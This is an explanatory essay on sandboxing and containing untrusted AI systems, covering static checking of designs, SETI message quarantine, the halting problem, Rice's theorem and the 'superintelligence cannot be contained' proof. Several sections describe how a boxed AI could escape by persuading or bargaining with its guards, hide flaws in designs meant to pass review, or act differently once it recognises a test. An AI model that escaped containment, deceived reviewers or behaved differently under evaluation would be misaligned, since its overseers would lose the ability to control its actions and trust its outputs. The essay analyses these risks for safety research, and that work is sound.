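# Sandboxing untrusted AI systems: whether a design can be checked without running it, and what containment can guarantee

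## What it means to put an AI system in a box

In computer security, a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a running program can read, change and send. Programmers use one to run software they have no particular reason to trust. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have borrowed the idea, often calling it "the box". They propose keeping a powerful and possibly dangerous system on sealed hardware, letting it exchange messages with a few people, and learning what it does before it can affect anything else. Much of the debate is about whether this containment would work, but the first question is whether anyone needs to run the system at all. If an expert could establish that a system was safe by reading its code, there would be far less need for a box.

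### Programs, weights and sandboxes

A program is a list of instructions in a formal language, and it does nothing until a computer runs it. Most present-day AI systems also have weights, which are numbers that a training process adjusts little by little until the system's outputs score well on whatever the developers measure. A large model has billions of them. A comparatively short program takes in a user's words, combines them with the weights in a very long series of multiplications and additions, and produces an answer. People wrote that program and can explain its lines, but the weights came from training, and the file that stores them has no comments explaining the numbers.

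A design, such as a blueprint or a recipe, describes a system or artefact, as opposed to being the thing in operation. Code and weights are both designs in this sense. A static check examines a design without executing it. Watching the design in operation requires running it somewhere, and a sandbox is a place to do that.

The glossary entry *Sandbox* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a tightly controlled environment that gives an untrusted application only essential permissions, usually without access to files or the network. Its example is the Java applet, a small program that a web page sent to a visitor's browser. The visitor didn't know who had written the applet, but the sandbox made running it tolerable. *A Flexible Containment Mechanism for Executing Untrusted Code* (Peterson, Bishop and Pandey, 2002) describes sandboxes as protection domains that enforce established security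 policies, and notes that each existing kind has limits on where it applies.

Specialists use the word "sandbox" loosely. In *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, Maass and colleagues (2016) collected 101 candidate papers, of which 49 used the term and only 14 defined it clearly enough to characterise. The definitions had two themes, encapsulation (a wall around the program) and policy enforcement (rules about what the program may do). Maass and colleagues combined the two in their own definition, in which the wall is there to impose a policy.

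An AI sandbox's policy deserves more attention than the image of a box suggests, because a sandbox can perfectly enforce a wrong policy. If the policy allows messages to one outside address, the sandbox will pass every message to that address, including those the operators would have stopped had they understood them.

Containment is broader than sandboxing and covers everything people rely on to keep a running system's effects within chosen limits: the sandbox, the staff around it, and the rules for using the system's output. A laboratory can have an excellent sandbox and poor containment. For example, if an operator takes a script written by a sandboxed model and runs it on the office network, the model's work is acting on the outside world even though nothing has broken through the sandbox.

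### Why run a system that one does not trust

One reason to put an AI system in a box is to test it. Developers who have just trained a model do not know everything it can do, and they would rather find out in a closed environment than after release. The other reason is to use its answers. A system that nobody would trust with access to a bank or a power station might still be able to prove a theorem or propose a drug, and people might want those results enough to keep running it in containment.

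These cases differ in what has to leave the box. After a test, it may be enough for a few people to learn a score or read a record of what the system did, and nobody has to act on anything it wrote. When people use the system's answers, the answers themselves leave the box and somebody acts on them. The extreme version of this arrangement is the oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI whose only action in the world is to answer questions.

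A well-known objection to putting an AI in a box is that each step that makes the system useful also opens a way for it to affect the world. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book against building superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts with an AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete with nobody allowed near it, which is safe but useless. It then supposes that the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its owners hope to obtain new technology. Alice will have to do many things she does not fully understand, since otherwise people could have managed without the AI, so in effect the AI can act in the world through her. The argument requires only that Alice carry out instructions whose full consequences she cannot see, not that the AI deceive or bewitch her.

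That much seems right. But the page also concludes that letting an unaligned AI affect the world at all means losing the safety, which is too hasty. Some answers require much less trust in their source than others. If a simple, independent program can verify a mathematical proof line by line, the theorem is as well established coming from a hostile author as from a friendly one. A blueprint for a machine that no engineer understands has to be taken almost entirely on trust. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much of what people want from an advanced AI is closer to the proof and how much is closer to the blueprint.

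### The system and its products

Someone may therefore need to check two kinds of design. One is the AI system itself, meaning its code and weights. The other is whatever the system produces, such as a program, a drug recipe, a machine, or a new AI model intended as its successor.

Whether an AI system is trustworthy is a separate question from whether its product is sound, though people tend to confuse the two. A well-behaved system can make an honest mistake in the design of a bridge, so engineers would still have to inspect products even if the problem of trustworthy AI were completely solved. A product that passes inspection also reveals rather little about the system that made it, since a malicious system can write a good sorting program, perhaps because it gains nothing by doing otherwise.

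The two kinds also differ in what it takes to run them. An AI system and a program it has written both run on a computer, so operators can put either in a sandbox. A drug acts in a body, and although chemists can test it first on cells and then on animals, which serve as partial sandboxes, eventually a person has to take it. A machine operates in the physical world, and a simulation of it is only as good as the physics that the modellers put in.

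Reviewers of ordinary software look for mistakes, but reviewers of a design produced by an untrusted AI must also consider that the AI may have expected the review and arranged the design to pass it. The page on boxing compares this to trying to understand a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick the people studying it. The comparison assumes that the AI is both far more capable than its reviewers and opposed to them. If either condition fails, the reviewers' job looks more like ordinary quality control, which is still difficult.

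A successor model is both a product, which its maker may have shaped to pass inspection, and an AI system, which can produce designs of its own. Whoever approves it has to ask everything they would ask about a program or a drug, as well as everything they would ask about the model that made it.

### Three questions

Suppose a model has written a program to balance the load on an electricity grid, and the company running the grid must decide whether to install it.

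**Can an examiner detect harm from the design alone?** The company's engineers could read the code themselves or use tools that analyse it without executing it. If they can show that the program never orders a dangerous switching operation, whatever readings it receives, they can install it regardless of who wrote it. But this is a behavioural property, a fact about what the program does when it runs, and it may be impossible for anyone to determine it from the code in a reasonable time. Reading the weights of the model that wrote the program is even less likely to work.

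If the engineers cannot check the design without running it, they could connect the program to a simulated grid inside a sandbox and watch what it does. They would then be relying on the sandbox, and on the hardware and software it runs on, to keep the program away from the real switches. That may be fairly easy with a grid controller, but it is harder with an AI system that is looking for a way out. For some designs, such as a self-replicating machine, it is not obvious what a harmless run would be.

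**If so, can people believe what they observe, and use it?** A month of good behaviour on the simulated grid is evidence of how the system behaves there, but the real grid may produce a combination of faults that the modellers left out. A capable AI system may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave accordingly. Using a result means taking it out of the box, so the engineers have to be confident about conditions they have not yet observed.

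The questions come in this order because each arises only if the previous one was answered a certain way. If examiners can settle the matter by reading the design, nobody needs a box. If they can't, and there is no harmless way to run the design, the only test left is to run it and risk the harm everyone feared. A box that holds perfectly but yields unreliable observations is still useful because it protects the world from the system, but its operators learn almost nothing.

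### Early statements of the idea

*Engines of Creation* (1986), by the engineer Eric Drexler, discusses confinement mainly for molecular machines. Drexler was concerned about the assembler, a machine of molecular size that could build almost anything, including copies of itself. The tactics he recommended to whichever group of countries led the field included "sealed assembler labs", assemblers of limited ability, and secrecy about the first steps. These were temporary measures to give the leaders time to develop "active shields", automated defences that protect without threatening anyone.

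In Drexler's plan, AI would design those shields. He imagined automated engineering systems that work a million times faster than human engineers, so running them for one year would give the leading force a million years' worth of engineering progress. He saw that other countries would want to know what a shield would do and, more important to them, what it would not do. For a space-based shield that might be built before assemblers, he suggested letting those countries inspect key designs, components and production steps. This is a static check on a product, and it might have worked for the missile defences of the 1980s. It is harder to see how inspectors would cope with a design a million engineering years ahead of their own.

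The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge read Drexler as claiming more broadly that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use the results of superhuman machines safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". In his thought experiment, a person is shut in their house with only limited data access to the outside, where their masters think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the person could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

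At that ratio, the prisoner does a year of thinking in about half a minute of its masters' time, and three weeks outside would be more than fifty thousand years inside. Drexler's automated engineers were to work at the same speed, so the speed that makes such a machine useful also makes it hard to contain. The prisoner in Vinge's story escapes through its advice, without breaking through any barrier, because its masters want the advice and act on it.

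Still, one analogy is not enough to support the word "intrinsically." A human prisoner wants to get out, but a machine might not. The story also assumes that the prisoner can think without interruption between messages, though masters who own the hardware could pause the machine. Pausing it would help less against a mind that was better than a human's, not merely faster. Vinge calls this "strong superhumanity" and admits that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like.

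He objected to building rules into the machine's mind for a different reason. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a device clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous version. This argument applies equally to boxes, since a boxed system is also less useful than a free one.

In 2002 Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, disputed a proposal to keep an AI on sealed hardware with a single communications channel to its programmers, who would let it out once they were convinced that it was safe. He did so by playing the AI himself in text chats with volunteer guards. In this proposal the box is a place for checking the system, and the plan depends on what ought to convince the programmers. By 2012, when *Thinking inside the box* appeared, the emphasis had moved towards a system that stays in the box and answers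 questions.

Companies now routinely give models tools, internet access and permission to run code, and *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* calls the old expectation of a sealed machine "quaint". Developers use sandboxes mainly for training and testing, and in 2026 some of OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a test environment. A model that passes its tests usually then runs outside the sandbox with the same weights, often with access to a customer's files and email.

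## The argument that some designs must be run to be examined

People who want to sandbox an untrusted AI system usually assume that reading its code and weights would not show whether it is safe. Their implicit argument has four premises.

1. Whether a design is safe depends on what it does in operation.
2. For some designs, no examiner can work out what they do from the description alone, with the time and knowledge available.
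3. The only other way to find out is to run them.
4. Running an unsafe design can do the harm that the examiners were looking for, unless something contains it.

If all four premises are true of a design, nobody can examine it safely without containment. The argument is valid, but its premises are true of only some designs, and it is easy to apply the conclusion to the others by mistake.

### A message from an unknown sender

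A long radio message from another civilisation would be a complete design by an unknown author. In the early 2000s Richard Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab in Illinois, suggested that researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) should treat such a message as possibly contaminated. Carrigan (2004), in *The Ultimate Hacker*, likened the danger to biological contamination from space. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) describes his follow-up paper, in which he observed that a sender could easily transmit so much information that the intent behind it would not be apparent. He estimated that a desktop operating system takes up about one gigabyte, and an education through graduate school between one and ten gigabytes. He proposed quarantining the signal by analysing it only on isolated machines.

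In *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018), the astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned argue that quarantine is not enough and that nobody could be certain a complex message was harmless. Their case gets stronger as the message gets more complicated.

The simplest message Hippke and Learned consider is a picture. One SETI puzzle from 2017 consisted of 1,902,341 bits. That number is 7 × 359 × 757, which suggests seven pictures, each 359 points by 757. A reader who notices this can print the bits as black and white squares and study the sheets with the computer switched off, so that nothing in the message executes during the reading. The remaining danger is the message's meaning. Hippke and Learned imagine a message announcing that the sender will make the Sun explode tomorrow, which could cause panic whether or not it was true. This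 is an exception to the first premise, because reading the message is what causes the harm. A sandbox can protect against this only by keeping the number of readers small.

A longer message might hold technical diagrams, equations and algorithms that nobody could reasonably print and examine by hand. Hippke and Learned give the example of TeX, which mathematicians use to typeset their papers. A formula in raw TeX is hard to read until a computer lays it out, and TeX is also a full programming language, so a document written in it is also a program.

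Compression makes this worse, because a compressed archive replaces repeated patterns with short references and looks like noise until a program expands them. Someone who opens a zip file already has a decompressor from a supplier they trust. An alien archive would have to include its own decompressor, and that code might take billions of steps to run. At one step a second, a person would need nearly 32 years to work through a billion steps. The readers would therefore use a computer, which would then be executing code from an unknown sender.

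The last message in the series opens with a greeting and the offer of a galactic library. The library is an AI that will learn the reader's language and answer questions, and it comes with instructions for running it. The receivers could store, copy and measure the file, but they would find out what the AI says only by running it.

Hippke and Learned conclude that nobody can assess beforehand the technical risks of anything beyond printable images and plain text. This wrongly puts the archive and the AI in the same class. A decompressor only has to read one string of bits and write another, and it may be a short program even if it runs for a long time. If the examiners can follow its method, they can write and run their own decompressor without ever running the sender's. But a sender could supply a decompressor so long and strange that nobody could follow it, and the second premise would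 then apply to the archive as well.

Carrigan's critics doubted that alien code would do anything at all on a terrestrial computer. In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, Leech argued that a sender light years away, with no feedback, could not know what machines the receivers used, and that the odds against a working virus were overwhelming. This is convincing for a virus, which has to exploit the particular machine it lands on, but not for the attached AI. A reader of the Centauri Dreams article pointed out that a message can describe a computer of the sender's choosing and supply code for it, leaving the receivers to make the code run.

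### Code that nobody wrote

The argument fits the attached AI better than the archive because the AI's behaviour is much harder to predict from its code. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that behaviour is hard to predict from code even when people wrote it, harder when the system has rewritten itself, and hardest when the system evolved.

The ordering fits programmers' experience. Programmers divide code into parts named for their purposes, and they still find most of their mistakes by running it. Once a system has rewritten itself, the names and comments may no longer describe what the parts do. Evolution keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone can read it, so an evolved system may not have separate parts with separate purposes.

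Today's model weights are closest to the evolved case, because ordinary training does not reward arrangements that people can follow. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky complains that nobody knows what is going on inside these "giant inscrutable matrices". He adds that a graph of a model's attention does not help someone who needs to know whether the model was planning to kill them.

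Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the list the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that reading weights looks like a hard problem, but thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic about it and poorly informed about the field. The second premise is therefore a claim about the state of a science, which could change. It is separate from the theorem, discussed in the next section, that no general method can decide such questions for every program.

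In principle, a person could work out a model's answer on paper. A typical model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each fragment of a word it writes. With ten billion weights, that is twenty billion operations per fragment, which would take more than six hundred years at one operation a second. But the person would be running the model by hand, not doing a static check of its weights.

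### Running a program without letting it act

The argument is weakest where it separates examining code on paper from running it on a computer. Hippke and Learned treat the first as safe and the second as dangerous, but working through code by hand with particular inputs takes the same steps as running it on those inputs. Running a program means having something carry out its instructions in order, and whatever does so need not be connected to anything else. Programmers call a program that does this for another program an interpreter. It adds two numbers when that is the next instruction, but if the next instruction is to send a message or start a motor, it can log the attempt and do nothing more.

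The difference is isolation. A pencil can only write, whatever sums are done with it, but an interpreter on a real computer is software, and a bug in it may let the program inside do things the interpreter was not meant to allow. The operating system and processor beneath it have flaws too. The fourth premise therefore depends on how good the isolation is, which is an engineering question. For the alien decompressor, the isolation could be very good, because the interpreter only needs to let the program read the archive and write the result, within limits on time and memory. Unless the isolation fails, the worst outcomes are that the program never finishes or that its result makes no sense.

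None of this helps with a design that works physically, such as a drug. An interpreter can step through a program because the program's instructions fully determine what comes next, but a drug's recipe does not specify what the drug will do in a liver.

It also leaves one route open for an AI that talks to people, since somebody reads the answers. A reply that a clerk spent centuries computing by hand would be as persuasive as the same reply from a computer. Hippke and Learned's objection to quarantine is almost entirely about this route. They let the reader design the box, and suggest a computer on the Moon with remote-controlled fusion bombs beside it. Then they suppose that the AI offers a cure for cancer in exchange for ten per cent more computing capacity. That looks like a good bargain, but once the operators accept it, they are trading with the AI and have no obvious place to stop.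 If the cure consists of blueprints for tiny robots, they must decide whether to release machines they do not understand. A guard on the night shift may have a daughter who is dying of cancer. Word may also get out, and a movement may form to free the AI.

From this Hippke and Learned conclude that any non-zero chance of escape in each period means the AI will eventually escape. This is correct if the chance stays the same. If the chance of escape in a month is *p*, the chance that the box holds for *n* months is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With *p* at one in a thousand, the box has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand months, but the chance of escape within a year is only about 1.2 per cent. The operators can stop after a year, and on the Moon they have bombs to do so. The calculation is a strong argument against keeping a dangerous system in a box indefinitely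 and a much weaker one against a short examination, although nobody knows what *p* would be in either case.

Hippke and Learned say that people would have to destroy a complex message in the risk-averse case, but they end by saying they "strongly encourage" reading one. Cosmos, an Australian science magazine, called this a "remarkable volte-face". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a risk that nobody can rule out may still be worth taking. Hippke and Learned judge the danger very small and the possible benefit very large. However, they offer no calculation for "very small", and in the previous paragraph they call the same risks impossible to assess beforehand, so their advice is best read as opinion.

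Quarantine also requires that nobody else has the design. The SETI community's declaration of principles asks discoverers to share their recordings with other scientists, and Hippke and Learned accept that containment is impossible if amateurs can pick up the signal. In *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, Cooper (2026) reports that the draft of a revised declaration still does not expressly address the risk. Michael Garrett, who leads the revision, told Cooper that people might study a download on a machine with no outside connections, but that with a very advanced sender there would probably always be some risk of a connection being made. Developers who publish a model's weights also give up quarantine, because anyone with the file and a large enough computer can run the model, however careful one laboratory is.

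### When an AI is the author

Leech's alien had found the Earth by its television and radio signals, but could only guess at Earth's computers and software. An AI trained on human writing may know a great deal about its examiners, including how they review code. If the AI is working against its examiners, its products are therefore a harder case than the message from space.

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply their comparison with a machine built by alien tricksters to someone who wants to confirm that an invention does "exactly what it says on the tin and nothing else". Confirming the "nothing else" requires far more than confirming the rest. A test can show that a water filter removes lead, but to show that the filter does nothing else, the examiner has to know what else it might do.

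*AGI Ruin* contains a more sweeping version of this argument. Yudkowsky considers what he calls a pivotal act, an action big enough to remove the danger from other people's AI systems. He argues that people cannot perform one now, so an AI that found a way would have to know something about the world that people do not. People would then be unable to trace all the results of its plan. If they could, the AI would have to be much weaker than people in that field. He concludes that no AI output is decisive enough to save the world, checkable by people, and safe to use only after they have checked it.

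His example is the design for an air conditioner, shown to someone in the thirteenth century. Even if the drawings were complete and accurate, the reader would not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics that nobody had yet discovered.

The example supports the second premise well. It also bears on the third, since the medieval reader could build the machine in a shed and feel the cold air. But they would not have learned everything about it by running it. Refrigeration engineers used chlorofluorocarbons as coolants for about forty years, in millions of working machines, before chemists worked out in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer.

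The doubtful step in Yudkowsky's argument is the inference that people cannot check something they could not have found themselves. Christiano thinks this claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in practical research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also rejects the idea that averting the danger depends on a single decisive act. He argues that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risk. These contributions would not have to be beyond human understanding.

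Everyday cases support Christiano's observation. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check, and that a team may spend years writing the code for a site like Instagram when anyone can quickly check whether the site works. But a person can check a sudoku by looking at the finished grid, while checking a website requires someone to run it. Much of the easy checking in research and development also depends on running the thing being checked, since engineers build a prototype and try it. Christiano's observation could therefore be entirely correct without refuting the third premise.

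A quick check of the website would show that photographs load, but not that the site sends copies of everybody's messages to a stranger. One harmful input is enough to prove a program unsafe, but proving it safe requires establishing that no such input exists. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need nearly 585 years to try them all. An untrusted author has to hide a flaw in only one place. Once somebody has found the flaw, anyone can confirm it by trying that input. This helps somewhat if people use one AI to look for mistakes in another's work, because they would have to confirm only the mistakes it reported. If the checking AI reported none, they would still have to decide whether it had looked hard enough and whether it was honest.

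John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the disagreement with Christiano goes well beyond AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) describes looking at his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find a flaw that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to receive work with important faults that they likewise don't know how to look for. He gives "approximately-zero" probability to Christiano's being right on this point, though he does not rule out that delegation might succeed anyway.

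The household examples show that checking is often bad in absolute terms, but not that it is harder than producing, since a disappointed refrigerator buyer could hardly have built a better one. Christiano's claim compares checking with producing, which is the right comparison for somebody deciding whether to do a job or delegate it. Wentworth's question matters more for somebody deciding whether a design might be catastrophic, because even if finding a flaw takes a hundredth of the effort that the design took, an examiner may not find it in time.

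The customer can reject a design they cannot follow and ask for a plainer one, an advantage that both the alien machine and the refrigerator obscure. They can keep asking until they get a design they can check, or give up. The second premise is only that some designs resist examination, which is acceptable to a customer if the others include something good enough. The real disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is over whether the others do, and the answer probably differs between fields.

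### Proofs and manuscripts

Checking untrusted work without running it looks most feasible in mathematics. In a formal proof, every line must follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, so a program can check each line without understanding the idea behind it. Lean, a language in which mathematicians write such proofs, does this checking with a fairly small core program. The checker rejects invalid proofs, but a hostile author can submit a valid proof of something other than what the reader wanted, perhaps by giving a familiar word an unfamiliar definition. People therefore still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

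As with TeX, though, a Lean source file can contain small programs that run while Lean assembles the proof. A cautious reader would assemble the proof in a sandbox, then pass only the finished proof to a separate checker, which doesn't execute anything the author wrote.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from the company's models on long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that a 249-page manuscript came with Lean proofs of all ten, and that the files contained no instance of "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a step they have not proved.

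On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model that it had not released. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, many of them came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors. Although the same model produced all the manuscripts, a reader can check those with Lean proofs by running a checker and looking carefully at what each theorem states, while specialists have to work through the arguments in the rest. In February, when it entered a contest of research-level problems called First Proof, OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review. Reviewing several hundred manuscripts at once would occupy a great many experts.

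However, neither group has to be run, so the argument for containment applies to neither. A manuscript that no machine can check takes a lot of work to examine, and the immediate harm from misjudging it is a false belief about mathematics.

Software could in principle join the first group if its author supplied a formal proof that the program is harmless, an arrangement called proof-carrying code. But someone would first have to define "harmless" in a formal language. In the discussion under his post, Wentworth gives the example of a contractor who delivers a large piece of C code. He says that formally stating what he wants the code to do would take at least as much work as writing it, even if he understood what he wanted well enough to state it.

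## What computability theory proves about checking a program

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. The proof leaves open whether a particular program can be checked by reading its code, although people sometimes cite it to argue that no AI system can be checked this way. The same limit applies to methods that run the program instead of reading it.

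### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. Many programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints a word and stops, or one that repeats a single instruction with no way out. Suppose somebody claims to have written a checker, H, that takes the text of any program and any input for it, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program halts on that input.

Anyone who had H could use it to write another program, G. The input to G is the text of some program p, and G does two things:

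1. It runs H to find out whether p halts when p's input is p's own text.
2. If H reports that p halts, G loops forever. If H reports that p does not halt, G stops.

Suppose G runs with its own text as input. If H outputs that G halts on this input, G loops forever. If H outputs that G does not halt, G halts. H's answer is wrong in both cases, but H was assumed to give a correct answer for every program, so H cannot exist.

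The argument assumes nothing about how H works. H could read the program, run it, or do both, so the theorem limits testing as much as it limits reading. Anyone who runs a halting program for long enough will see it stop, but if a program never halts, no amount of running it will confirm that.

The same is true of a rule against doing something harmful. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must decide whether programs will ever perform one forbidden action, which he calls opening the safe. One of his programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will never open the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the eighteenth century. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps, in which it got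 past two million without opening the safe, but this does not show that it never will.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about halting to a broad class of program properties. For each input, a program either returns an output or runs forever, and this mapping is the function it computes. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on this function, so two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of this kind, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

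*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the example of the function that adds one to a number. If a teacher set this function as a programming exercise, no marking program could accept every possible correct answer and reject every wrong one, by Rice's theorem.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general form of the proof, which turns a perfect marking program into a solution of the halting problem. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, we can write a new program that takes a number n, runs p on x, ignores the result, and then returns n + 1. If p halts on x, the new program is a correct answer to the exercise, although perhaps a slow one. If p does not halt, the new program never returns anything, so it is wrong. Marking the new program would therefore show whether p halts on x.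 The same method works for any other non-trivial property of the function a program computes, with "correct" and "wrong" swapped if a program that never returns anything has the property.

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of a program's behaviour. It doesn't prevent us from counting a program's instructions or searching its text for the word "delete". Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives the example of the number of states in a Turing machine, the idealised computer of Turing's proof. The machine moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A finite table tells it what to do for each combination of its current state and the symbol in front of it. The number of states is a non-trivial property, but it can be read from the table. Speed also falls outside Rice's theorem, because a fast program and a slow one can compute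 the same function.

### The harm checker

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied these ideas to an AI far more intelligent than people. They published a revised version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, and it attracted wide press coverage.

The argument uses two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) disables the program if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE, so it can work only if Harm does.

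To show that Harm cannot exist, they describe a program called HaltHarm, whose input is a Turing machine T together with an input I for that machine. It has two lines:

1. Execute T on I.
2. Execute HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.

If T halts on I, HaltHarm reaches its second line and harms people. If T never halts on I, HaltHarm stays on its first line, which harms nobody because a Turing machine only moves symbols around on its own tape. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I. Anyone could find out whether T halts on I, without running anything dangerous, by giving Harm the text of HaltHarm with T and I as HaltHarm's input. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every machine and input, which is impossible.

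The proof is correct, but it does not fully support the paper's title. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act the rest of the time. Keeping every program locked up forever would protect everyone but would not meet this definition. In the journal version, they even begin by supposing that the AI is already perfectly contained, and ask whether experts could verify that it was harmless before letting it out. The theorem is about that decision and does not show that containment would fail. It also does not support the headline of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

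A reader can sometimes check a program without simulating it. If the program's text contains no instruction that acts on the outside world, the reader can see that it will not act on the outside world. Before their proof, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that checking a program for harm must not itself harm anyone, and that a checker "must simulate" the program in isolation. The second claim does not follow from the first. If it were true, it would strongly support the view that some designs can be examined only by running them.

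The theorem does not need the premise that a checker must simulate the program. The proof assumes only that Harm gives a correct verdict on every program in a finite time, by whatever means. Without the premise, the theorem is stronger because it also covers checkers that never simulate anything. A computer can simulate any program step by step, although the paper's abstract suggests that this is impossible. But if the program never finishes, a simulating checker has no general way to determine that it can stop simulating.

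Fox objects to the paper on different grounds. In the paper, Rice's theorem is said to cover any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, but his count of states is a counterexample. He accepts that if harm depends only on a program's outputs, as it does in the paper, then it is undecidable, meaning no checker can settle it for every program. He would also require a contained machine to keep secrets while it is working. A program might write a secret on its tape, where an observer could see it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. Another program could give the same answer without ever writing down the secret, so containment in Fox's sense depends on more than the function a program computes. He concludes that Rice's theorem does not apply and that the question remains open.

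Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but the HaltHarm construction does not depend on it. If the second line is changed to print the secret, and the first line is encoded so that T's own workings never spell out the secret, the program is contained in Fox's sense exactly when T never halts. No checker can therefore decide containment in that sense either.

### All programs and one program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that engineers need to understand the program in front of them and don't need a method that works on arbitrary programs. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) also stress the word "arbitrary" in their impossibility proof in *On the Undecidability of Artificial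 Intelligence Alignment*. Even Yampolskiy (2020), who argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI, accepts that someone can verify a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses from its source code.

Computability theory does not rule out a correct halting checker for one program and one input. The program either halts or doesn't, so a checker that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" must be right. Someone still has to find out which, and that can be hard even for a program of a few lines. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stops when it finds one will halt only if the conjecture is false, which nobody has been able to settle.

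Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any Turing machine, and that its input, the state of the world, could contain any program. Checking one fixed AI would then be as hard as checking all programs, because a checker would have to predict what the AI would do with each program it might meet. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary programs. People with pencil and paper can carry out any calculation, but they choose which ones to do, and they have reasons for choosing them.

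That answers the assumption as stated, because a system that can run any program need not run every program it encounters. It is less reassuring about today's agents, which often run code they find in a customer's files or on the internet. Their operators usually use sandboxes and run-time monitors to limit what such code can reach, rather than trying to predict everything it will do.

Alfonseca and colleagues also consider whether builders could use only programs they can verify. They answer that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, is available only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligent machine would be written in a language that can express any computation, would have powerful sensors, and would take the state of the world as its input. They think these features are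 unavoidable if people want help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

The point about the language is weak. Some programs in a general-purpose language are impossible to verify, but a programmer can also use any such language to write CSER's example of a predictable program, which prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. The breadth of the inputs is a more serious difficulty, because a proof would have to cover all of them. This is a reason to expect verification to be hard, but the theorem does not show that it is impossible.

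### Refusing what nobody can prove safe

Any checker that always gives a verdict must be wrong about some programs, but its designer can ensure that it errs only by rejecting harmless programs, never by passing dangerous ones. The paper overlooks this distinction when it concludes that, in practice, people will at best have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

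A sound check never passes an unsafe design, though it may reject safe ones. A check that rejects every design is sound but useless. A better check passes only programs whose text contains no instruction for the forbidden action. This uses an easily checked property of the text to guarantee a property of behaviour. It will reject some harmless programs, such as one that contains the instruction in a section that never runs.

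Pérez-Acle proves that every sound check on the safe-opening rule fails to certify infinitely many safe programs, and he shows how to construct one. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that the check would accept, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound check can never accept such evidence, because the program would then open the safe. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays shut, so the program is safe but uncertified, although it does nothing useful.

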